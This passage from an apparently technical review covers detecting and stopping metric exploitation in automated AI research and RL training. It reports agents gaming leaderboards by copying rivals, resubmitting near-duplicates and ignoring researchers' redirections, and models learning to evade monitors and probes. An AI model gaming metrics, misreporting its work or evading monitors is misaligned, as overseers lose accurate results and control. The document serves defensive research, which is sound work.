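Exploitation of random noise is hard to see in any one submission, because the work may be sound. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs automated research projects, describes several examples in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). In each run, four to six Claude agents work on the same task, usually for about 16 hours, and produce a couple of hundred submissions, each containing a hypothesis and a result. The system scores each submission on a held-out metric and posts the score to a leaderboard that all the agents can read. The metric's cases are hidden, but the agents see every score, so in practice they are optimising the metric.

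In the first run, the agents had to teach a model invented groups of items, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could supply a missing item. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well. Closer inspection showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public metric and was optimising the held-out one directly. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row.

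Resubmitting the same work can raise an agent's score because the leaderboard keeps each agent's best result. If repeated scores are normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation s, the best of ten will be 1.54s above that value on average, and the best of 100 will be 2.51s above it. Averaging the scores of identical submissions would remove this advantage, but an agent could avoid that by changing a word or a random seed, so a monitor also has to look for nearly identical submissions.

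In another run, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and language-model judges scored the drafts. One agent noted that the same text had received scores of both 5.75 and 3.0. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents were mostly resubmitting it in the hope of a higher score.

Arcadia Impact's researchers tried to redirect the agents by asking for new ideas, changing the scoring weights and supplying a draft of their own. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. Their original task was to maximise the score, so the later requests conflicted with it. A rerun with a different Claude model and no interventions produced the same behaviour. The assignment may have encouraged this, since the agents had to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance.

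After restarting with a fresh context, one agent in the rerun stopped resubmitting its rivals' work and began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to chasing the score. This is only one case, but it suggests that clearing the context may not help for long if the incentive remains.

### Asking the agents what they are doing

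The researchers found many of these episodes through check-ins, in which they copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy questions, including what its current goal is and whether it would behave differently without the competition. A judge then scores the agent's stated goal and behaviour from 0, for pursuing only the measurement, to 100, for pursuing what the researchers wanted. The agent with the near-identical submissions replied that without the competition it would "stop the lottery-ticket phase much earlier".

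The check-ins revealed gaming that the researcher had missed in the first run, and stretches of real work in the rerun of the blog-post task, which the researcher had dismissed. The submissions are hard to read unaided because the agents' language becomes more obscure as a run continues. One title from a different run ended "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

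Answers to direct questions are still weak evidence. An agent can lie, as the researchers acknowledge, and a question about the competition encourages it to blame the competition. Agents can also be wrong about their own work, like the one in Park and Choi's experiment that claimed an improvement in every round. Arcadia Impact does not report how often a low check-in score was a false alarm, or how often an agent that was gaming the metric got a high one.

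The submissions are stronger evidence than what the agent says about them, since ten near-duplicates in a row will be in the log regardless of its answer. A check-in is most useful for choosing which part of the log to read. A team can also run check-ins on saved conversations after a run has ended and compare the answers from different steps. The wording of the question may influence every answer, but it cannot easily explain a sudden change between two steps.

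### Similar experiments without exploitation

Repetition in a log can also mean that an agent is stuck, not that it is exploiting the metric. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) analysed about 100 experiments in which one agent designed an image classifier. After rapid early progress, the agent kept only 6 of its next 29 changes, which gained an average of 0.17 percentage points.

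Much later, the agent tried five narrow variations on its best design, and all of them failed. In its notes from this period, it called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-revert rule, which favours small, safe changes. Here, too, the agent's notes did not reliably predict what it did, although there was no sign that it was exploiting the score.

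The scores help separate the two patterns. This agent made a different change each time, and the loop rejected most of them, so the score stayed nearly flat. Arcadia Impact's agents resubmitted almost the same work, and their scores rose whenever they got lucky. An alarm that counted only similar submissions might not distinguish the two.

Stopping the classifier run at its first plateau, when its best accuracy was 95.10%, would have been a false stop. After the plateau, the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and allowed larger code changes, and accuracy reached 96.59%.

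In another of Arcadia Impact's runs, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that the behaviour survived further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then devised harder tests of their own and produced a useful method. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the three runs they describe, but a rule that halts a loop when its score stops rising would have ended it near the start.

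### Breaking an average into its parts

A log often contains the separate results behind an overall score, and these can reveal damage that the average hides. If region r has weight wᵣ in the score, then

change in overall score = Σ wᵣ × (change in region r).

If a region has a weight of 5%, a drop of 0.086 there lowers the overall score by only 0.0043, which small gains elsewhere can cancel.

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes a case of this in a model that predicts how much land wildfires burn. The model predicted too much burning in several regions with few fires. An agent searched for a better formula, and an obvious improvement was to lower the predictions. But the same change can make the model worse in boreal forests, which do burn. The agent produced two versions of one idea.

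| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal regions |
|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

A keep-or-revert rule would choose the aggressive version because it scored 0.0007 higher, a difference Srinivasan and Paragiri consider within the noise. Their system instead sent the regional results to a separate judge, which rejected the aggressive version, and the run accepted the gentler one. The judge and the agent both used GPT-5.5, so different training cannot explain the judge's decision. Instructions alone may not be enough, since an agent without the outside judge also damaged the boreal regions even though its prompt required regional checks.

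Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as "one clean instance" and do not estimate how often such an audit would change a decision or reject a sound candidate. A team could easily reject a sound candidate if it checks many regions of a score and objects to any decline. With ten independent regions and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, at least one false alarm would occur about 40% of the time. A team can reduce this risk by deciding before the run which regions matter and how large a drop is acceptable, and by repeating the evaluation when a region appears to get worse.

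The same system also reopened two runs that the agent had declared finished. In one, the agent tried more combinations of changes and still kept the original model. In the other, the agent had tried to stop at a candidate whose score was within the noise of the original's, and the system required it to keep working. Srinivasan and Paragiri do not report that the extra search found a better model in either run.

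## Deciding when to stop or roll back

An alarm doesn't have to end a run. A team can respond to one in at least five ways, listed here roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Cost if the alarm was false | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the latest candidate | One real gain, which the loop may find again | Any exploit already in the kept version |
| Pay for a better measurement | Computing or reviewers' time | Everything, until the result arrives |
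| Return to the last sound version | Every real gain since that version | The flaw in the score, which the loop can find again |
| Repair the evaluator | Experts' time, and scores that no longer match earlier ones | Flaws that nobody has noticed |
| End the run | All the gains still to come | The same flaw, waiting for the next run |

Even the mildest response can lose many real improvements if the detector is poor. The judge in Park and Choi's web-page experiment rejected 38% of them. Improving the measurement makes most sense when the check is in doubt, as with the two GPU programs that failed Gallego's held-out test only because the test left no room for a gain.

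### When stopping pays

Let p be the probability, given everything the team knows, that the loop is exploiting its score. Write C_false for the cost of a false stop and C_miss for the cost of a missed one. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false, because it is a mistake only if the loop was honest. Continuing has an expected cost of p · C_miss. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false,

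which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed stop and a false stop are equally harmful, the team should stop once p passes 50%. The threshold drops to 20% if a missed stop is four times as harmful as a false one, and to 5% if it is nineteen times as harmful.

A false stop loses the gains the loop would still have made, takes people's time to investigate, and means the loop has to be restarted. A missed stop wastes the computing done after exploitation begins, lets later candidates build on the exploit, and allows any harm the bad version does once people use it. An overnight run like Karpathy's does 12 trials an hour and finds about one improvement in every 35 trials. A false stop eight hours before morning would therefore lose 96 trials, or two to three improvements. A missed stop would waste the same eight hours and may also leave a damaged program that someone has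 to repair, so the threshold for stopping would be a probability of exploitation somewhat below 50%. It would be far lower for a model released directly to customers.

The harm from failing to stop the loop also depends on when the team will next check it. If the next check is an hour away, continuing risks little more than an hour's work, so waiting for more evidence is often reasonable.

The same arithmetic shows how much a better measurement is worth. Suppose a false stop loses 20 units and a missed stop loses 60, so the threshold for stopping is 25%. At p = 36%, the expected loss is 12.8 units from stopping and 21.6 from continuing. A test that settled the question would be worth running if it used less than 12.8 units. At p = 5%, it would be worth at most 3 units, the expected loss from continuing.

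Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, apply this kind of reasoning to a loop in which a model repeatedly rewrites a program. Let x be the best score so far, β the value of a perfect score and c the price of one more round. The value of being at score x after k rounds is

V_k(x) = max{ βx, −c + E[V_{k+1}(x′)] },

where x′ is the best score after another round. The loop should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. Hammar and colleagues ran three models for ten rounds on 50 programming tasks, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. Expected gains shrank as the score rose, so the rule becomes simple: continue while β times the expected gain from one more round exceeds c. In their tests, this approach was more cost-efficient than earlier stopping rules.

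Their c, the price of calling the model, was between a quarter of a cent and one cent. The formula has no penalty for exploitation. It counts a higher x as better work, so an exploit that raised x would make the extra round look worthwhile.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

The rule needs a value for p, which can't be calculated from a detector's sensitivity and specificity alone. When Bertran and colleagues provoked their agents into overfitting, the reproduction test caught all 38 exploited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the 64 others. In that sample, 38 of the 44 alarms (86%) were correct, but that share depends on how common exploitation was, at 37% of checkpoints.

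Suppose that only 5% of checkpoints are exploited in ordinary use. Out of 1,000 checkpoints, the test would flag all 50 exploited ones. It would also flag 6/64 of the other 950, or about 89. Only 50 of the 139 alarms, or 36%, would be correct.

An alarm from this test would therefore raise p from 5% to 36%. By the rule above, stopping is then justified if a missed stop is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a false one. Before the alarm, a missed stop would have had to be more than 19 times as harmful.

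The 36% figure is a rough estimate. With only 64 honest checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 19%, which would put the share of correct alarms anywhere from about 54% down to 22%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the checkpoints came from a small number of runs.

Repeated checking makes false alarms almost certain. If a team checks an honest run 50 times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

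1 − (58/64)⁵⁰ = 99%.

The team should expect nearly five false alarms in a run of that length. Stopping at the first alarm would therefore end almost every such run, even when the loop isn't exploiting the metric.

### Requiring a second signal

A team can act only when two detectors agree. Let f be the chance that one detector flags an honest checkpoint. If two detectors have the same f and their errors are independent, both flag an honest checkpoint with probability f². If their errors have a correlation of r, the probability is

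f² + r · f(1 − f).

The results below assume that f = 6/64, that 5% of checkpoints are exploited, and that both detectors catch every exploit. The correlation of 0.39 is the one Kohli measured between judges.

| Rule | Alarms that are right | Chance of a false alarm in 50 honest checks |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 36% | 99% |
| Two, independent errors | 86% | 36% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 56% | 88% |
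| Two, identical errors | 36% | 99% |

Moderate correlation between judges removes most of the benefit of adding another one, so a different kind of signal, such as a rerun on new cases, is more useful.

Requiring agreement also lets more exploits through. If two independent detectors each catch 80% of exploits, both will flag only 64% of them. Acting on either alarm would catch 96%, but with a false-alarm rate of f = 6/64 per detector, it would also flag 18% of honest checkpoints.

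The team can use a slow or labor-intensive second test if it runs only after the first raises an alarm. In the example with 1,000 checkpoints, the team would run it 139 times. This order works well with a fast automatic monitor as the first test and human review or a slow held-out evaluation as the second.

A detector's errors can also be correlated over time. If an honest run's unusual style sets off the detector once, it will probably do so again at the next check. In the extreme case, the detector gives the same result for a run every time, so it flags about 9% of honest runs at all 50 checks and never flags the rest. Fewer honest runs then get a false alarm than if errors were independent, but three alarms in a row are no stronger evidence than one.

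### Patience rules

A patience rule ends a run after k checks in a row without improvement, or after k declines in a row. It is easy to apply, and people have long used it in ordinary model training.

Noise alone can trigger a rule that stops the loop after k consecutive declines. If quality is flat and each measurement has independent noise, the chance that k + 1 scores arrive in descending order is 1 in (k + 1)!, or 1 in 6 for k = 2 and 1 in 24 for k = 3. Over 50 checks of a flat run, a team should expect about two sequences of three consecutive declines. Raising k to 4 reduces the expected number to about 0.4 but delays every real stop by one check.

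*EvalStop* adds a patience rule to the scheduler of a shared computing cluster. When a job's score on a downstream evaluation falls k times in a row, the scheduler ends the job, saves its best checkpoint and gives its processors to other jobs. In a simulator with a mixture of healthy and exploiting training runs, not labelled for the scheduler, it caught 99% of the exploiting runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones, and 98% of the runs it stopped were exploiting. Compared with a scheduler that prioritises jobs with the least estimated time remaining, it cut wasted computing by 22% and finished jobs 9% sooner on average.

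The simpler rules, which stopped a run at a fixed point or when the training loss levelled off, either ended 65% of the healthy runs or missed more than half of the exploiting ones. At least 89% of *EvalStop*'s alarms were correct when the share of exploiting runs varied between 20% and 80%. If only 5% of runs were exploiting and *EvalStop*'s error rates stayed the same, about 78% of its alarms would be correct.

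These are good results for such a simple rule, but they come from simulated scores. Real gold scores can dip and recover, or miss the exploit altogether, as Arena-Hard did with the self-praising model.

A loop that revises text can apply patience to the drafts themselves, stopping when they no longer change. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) measures this change by converting each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computing the distance between consecutive drafts. The method is meant to replace a fixed number of rounds, which wastes money on easy tasks and cuts hard ones short. It would probably have stopped the Arcadia Impact agents that kept resubmitting the same blog post, but it would not stop a loop that keeps adding flattery, because those drafts keep changing.

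### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate has that rate only if the team checks once. If the team runs the test at 50 independent checks, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one false alarm. Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks.

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed and triggers an alarm when the total passes a set limit. Evidence for a change raises the total and evidence against it lowers it, but never below zero. Without that floor, a long period of good behaviour could push the total so low that a later change would go unnoticed.

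*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) adapts this idea to loops that revise prompts or written skills. Each round, the loop scores the current version and a new candidate on the same n validation cases. For each case, let X be +1 if the candidate fixes it, −1 if it breaks it and 0 if nothing changes. The team running the loop chooses ε, the smallest average gain that would justify another round. Yin and colleagues use 0.01, or one percentage point.

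The test works like a series of bets that the average gain is below ε. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it, for every case, by

1 + λ(ε − X),

where λ, between 0 and 0.5, sets the size of the bet. If the candidates really do gain at least ε on average, the bets lose money on average or at best break even. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks.

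Suppose there are 200 cases and λ is 0.4. A candidate that changes nothing multiplies the stake by 1.004²⁰⁰, or 2.2. A good candidate that fixes eight cases and breaks two multiplies it by 0.07. If a good round comes first and four empty rounds follow, the stake ends at only 1.8, because it has to recover its early loss. To avoid this, Yin and colleagues start a new stake of 1 every round and watch the largest. With a fixed λ, the largest stake after round t is

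M_t = L_t · max(1, M_{t−1}),

where L_t is the factor for that round. This is CUSUM with multiplication in place of addition. In the example, M goes from 0.07 to 2.2, 4.9, 11 and 24, and the alarm sounds at the fourth empty round.

The new stakes weaken the guarantee. Each has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but a long run contains many. For the whole procedure, Yin and colleagues prove that a loop that is still improving will run for at least 20 rounds on average before a false alarm. Most of their runs had a budget of 40 rounds. To average at least 400 rounds, a team would have to raise the limit from 20 to 400, and the alarm would then take about twice as long to go off on a plateau.

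The test also needs many cases. With the largest permitted bet, it takes about three rounds to raise an alarm for a plateau when there are 200 cases, but 25 rounds when there are 24.

A more basic problem is that the test measures the average proposal, while a keep-or-revert loop benefits from the best ones. Suppose one proposal in ten gains 3 points and the other nine each lose 2. The average change is −1.5 points, so the alarm will sound, but the loop discards the nine failures and gains 3 points every ten rounds. Karpathy's loop, which reverted most of its edits, may well have had this pattern. The method suits loops in which most proposals help until progress runs out.

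The test also does not detect exploitation directly. It is based on the loop's own validation score, so a sudden gain from an exploit looks like excellent progress and does not trigger the alarm. At round 16 of one experiment, on a set of maths questions called LiveMath, the loop adopted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, because "A" was often the right answer. The alarm had gone off at round 8, after a long stretch without progress, so stopping then would have avoided this exploit, but the test might have missed one at round 3.

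### What stopping early gave up

After the alarm, Yin and colleagues continued their runs to the full budget to compare the version the test would have returned with the one the full run selected. The last column shows changes on unseen questions, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | Alarm round | Budget | Tokens saved | Full-run accuracy | Change from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
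| SearchQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 40 | 91.6% | 82.0% | +0.4 |
| SearchQA, Qwen3-32B | 12 | 40 | 75.3% | 72.9% | +0.2 |
| SearchQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 40 | 68.9% | 81.1% | −1.0 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 40 | 89.8% | 98.2% | −0.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 8 | 40 | 84.5% | 95.8% | −1.6 |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 40 | 92.6% | 95.8% | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 | 16 | 48.4% | 33.7% | −1.2 |

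None of the seven differences is statistically significant, and Yin and colleagues describe the performance as comparable. But all three results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are losses. Pooling them gives a loss of about 1.1 points of accuracy, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if the three comparisons were independent. Saving about nine-tenths of the tokens may justify that loss.

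On a spreadsheet benchmark, the validation score kept rising from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, and the test did not trigger. That is encouraging, but one run is limited evidence of how often the test would stop a run that is still improving.

The comparison in the table comes closest to measuring the loss from false stops, but it doesn't separate runs that had finished improving from runs that the test cut short. *EvalStop* counts the healthy runs that it stopped but does not estimate how much they would have gained, and Hammar and colleagues count only the price of each round. None of these studies measures how much quality a team loses when it mistakes genuine improvement for exploitation and stops the run. Teams that use the rule p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss) therefore have to estimate C_false from their own past runs.

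Stopping can also improve the result. Miao and colleagues stopped training when outlying responses increased, and got a better model than full training produced. But agents that decide for themselves when to stop often stop too soon. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model chose changes to make programs run faster. It tended to quit after one large gain or several failures, and the researchers added a prompt telling it to keep looking. More searching does not always help. When Srinivasan and Paragiri's system reopened the wildfire-model run, the agent still kept the original model.

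### Choosing the version to return to

An alarm comes after the change it detects, so going back one version is often not enough. Yin and colleagues estimate when progress ended by finding the largest stake at the time of the alarm. This should be the stake that started near the change, because stakes that started earlier took losses in the good rounds and those that started later missed some of the evidence. In the example with four empty rounds, the largest stake is the one from round 2, so the team would return to the version kept after round 1.

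For Qwen3-32B on SearchQA, the alarm sounded at round 12 and the method returned the version from round 8. On GSM8K, the same model's alarm sounded at round 8 and the method returned the version from round 1, losing 1.6 points. The estimate of when the change happened hardly depended on the settings. With DeepSeek on SearchQA, changing ε and the alarm limit moved the alarm anywhere between rounds 3 and 10, but the estimate stayed at round 2. Halving the number of validation cases moved the estimate to round 4.

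A team that has saved every version can use the estimate to choose a few for a more expensive gold score, then return to the best of those. This protects against going back too far, which throws away real gains, and against not going back far enough.

Restoring the program or the model may not remove the exploit completely. Agents often keep notes, saved results or a shared memory, and they can copy old answers from these, as Wahi's contract-reviewing agents did. A rollback should therefore cover those files too. In weight training, the team also needs the optimiser's saved state to resume from the same point.

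Rolling back without fixing the score may only delay the problem. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model ten times in a coding environment with a known loophole, changing the order of the data each time. All ten runs ended up exploiting the loophole.

### Using the alarm as a training signal

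A team can penalise the outputs that a monitor flags instead of stopping the run. Wong and colleagues tested this with language-model judges and with probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in exploitation. With the loophole closed, models trained with the standard judge solved only slightly more problems than before training, and models trained with a probe solved slightly fewer.

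The rewards help to explain why. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. Let s be the monitor's sensitivity, f its false-alarm rate and q the share of problems the model can solve honestly. If every program compiles and every exploit passes, an exploit earns 3.5 − 3s on average and an honest attempt earns 3q + 0.5 − 3f. Honest work pays better only when

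s − f > 1 − q.

The models could solve about 35% of the problems when exploitation began rising sharply, so s − f had to exceed 0.65. The standard judge was 86% accurate before training, but it caught only 67% of exploits and flagged 3.5% of honest work, so s − f was 0.64. Exploitation therefore earned slightly more reward than honest work from the start.

Training then made the judge less accurate, because the model learned to produce the kinds of exploits the judge tended to miss. To isolate this effect, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, which gave the model no pattern to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The 70% monitor is the better evidence, because it caught about as many exploits as the real judge and raised many more false alarms, while the 90% monitor caught far more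 exploits.

Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which judge would work. Qwen3 235B was 86% accurate and GLM 5.1 was 85% accurate, but with the loophole closed, models trained under Qwen3 235B solved 12.7% of problems and those trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%. Judges also shared weaknesses. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. The calculation that assumes two detectors make independent errors would therefore be far too optimistic here.

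Stronger penalties suppressed more exploitation, but with the heaviest penalty, applied in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe did not flag. Screening, a milder method, drops flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them. It stopped models from changing their internal activations to avoid the probe, but some still exploited the loophole in ways the probe missed. Even with perfect labels, screening failed in four out of ten runs. It removed successful exploits but kept rewarding attempts that came close.

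False alarms also did harm. In one run with a very sensitive probe, about 60% of outputs set it off early in training, although none was an exploit. The model never turned to exploitation, but it still learned to avoid setting off the probe. Afterwards, the probe caught only 48% of a fixed set of known exploits, down from 89%. This run would have looked like a complete success to anyone who read only the outputs.

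Easier problems raise q, so by the inequality they should reduce exploitation, and they did. On the easiest training set, 60% of unmonitored runs exploited the loophole, and exploitation began to rise sharply about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues combined several such changes in two other tasks. In a medical-advice task, where the exploit was to agree with a patient's wrong guess, the improved judge reduced exploitation to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge eliminated the strategy of inventing facts, but the improved probe reduced exploitation by only nine percentage points.

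These results all come from one model with 4 billion parameters and loopholes that the researchers knew about, but they are still good evidence for keeping at least one monitor out of training. A monitor that only halts or rolls back a run gives the loop much less to learn from. However, a team that keeps restarting until the monitor raises no alarm is slowly selecting for runs that evade it.

### Repairing the evaluator

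Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, describe a system called VeriFine that uses stagnation as a reason to repair the judge. The system trains a model to explain and choose driving actions, and a judge that looks at the scene scores its answers. A separate, fixed judge compares answers to 2,134 scenarios with reference answers that people have checked. Let ΔP be the change in the fixed judge's score since the last check and ΔR the change in the training judge's score. Every 150 training steps, the system calculates

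the average of the last four values of ΔP, and G = |ΔR − ΔP|.

A small average means progress has stalled, and a large G means the two judges no longer agree on how much the model has improved. When both occur, experts score selected difficult cases, and an agent rewrites the judge's criteria to match. The threshold is 0.5. Because G ignores the sign, a team should also check which of the two scores rose.

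The first judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on ordinary driving scenes but only 0.07 on harder scenes that the improved model struggled with. After the repair, the correlation on the harder scenes was 0.74.

Runs on randomly chosen data, where only the judge differed, give the clearest evidence that this improved training. The untrained model scored 60.6 out of 100 by the fixed judge. Models trained against the first, second and third versions of the judge scored 58.7, 65.3 and 68.5. When the judge also chose the training data, the final model reached 71.6.

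Zhou and colleagues trained each new model from the same starting version, so VeriFine combines a repaired evaluator with a complete rollback. This avoids carrying old exploits forward but requires a full training run each time, and the two repairs also required human scores for 612 cases. The experiments compare different judges and data but not different rules for when to intervene, so a team that recalibrated its judge at regular intervals might do equally well.

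### Forecasting onset before a run

Before starting the full run, a team can also try to estimate when exploitation will begin. SimHack, a simulator by Deng and colleagues, represents each training problem by the probabilities that the model answers correctly, exploits the score, or does something else. The simulator draws a batch of answers, uses patterns learned from real runs to estimate how every probability would change if those answers were rewarded, and repeats the process. A hundred simulated runs give a range of training steps at which exploitation is likely to begin.

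Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when exploitation would begin under eight ways of training a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating the onset from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. The simulator also ranked the training methods by onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

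The team then used the forecasts to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real runs, these delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings, and accuracy before onset was about 5% higher in relative terms. That accuracy figure assumes training stops exactly at onset, which no real detector can guarantee.

Putting easy problems first made exploitation begin sooner, which seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems delay it. The likely explanation is that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, when few honest solutions compete with an exploit.

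A forecast can supply the starting value of p for the stopping rule. A team might check rarely at first and more often as the run approaches the step by which a fifth of the simulated runs had begun exploiting the metric. The forecast requires earlier runs in the same environment with every exploit labelled, so it covers only loopholes the team already knows about and has not managed to close.
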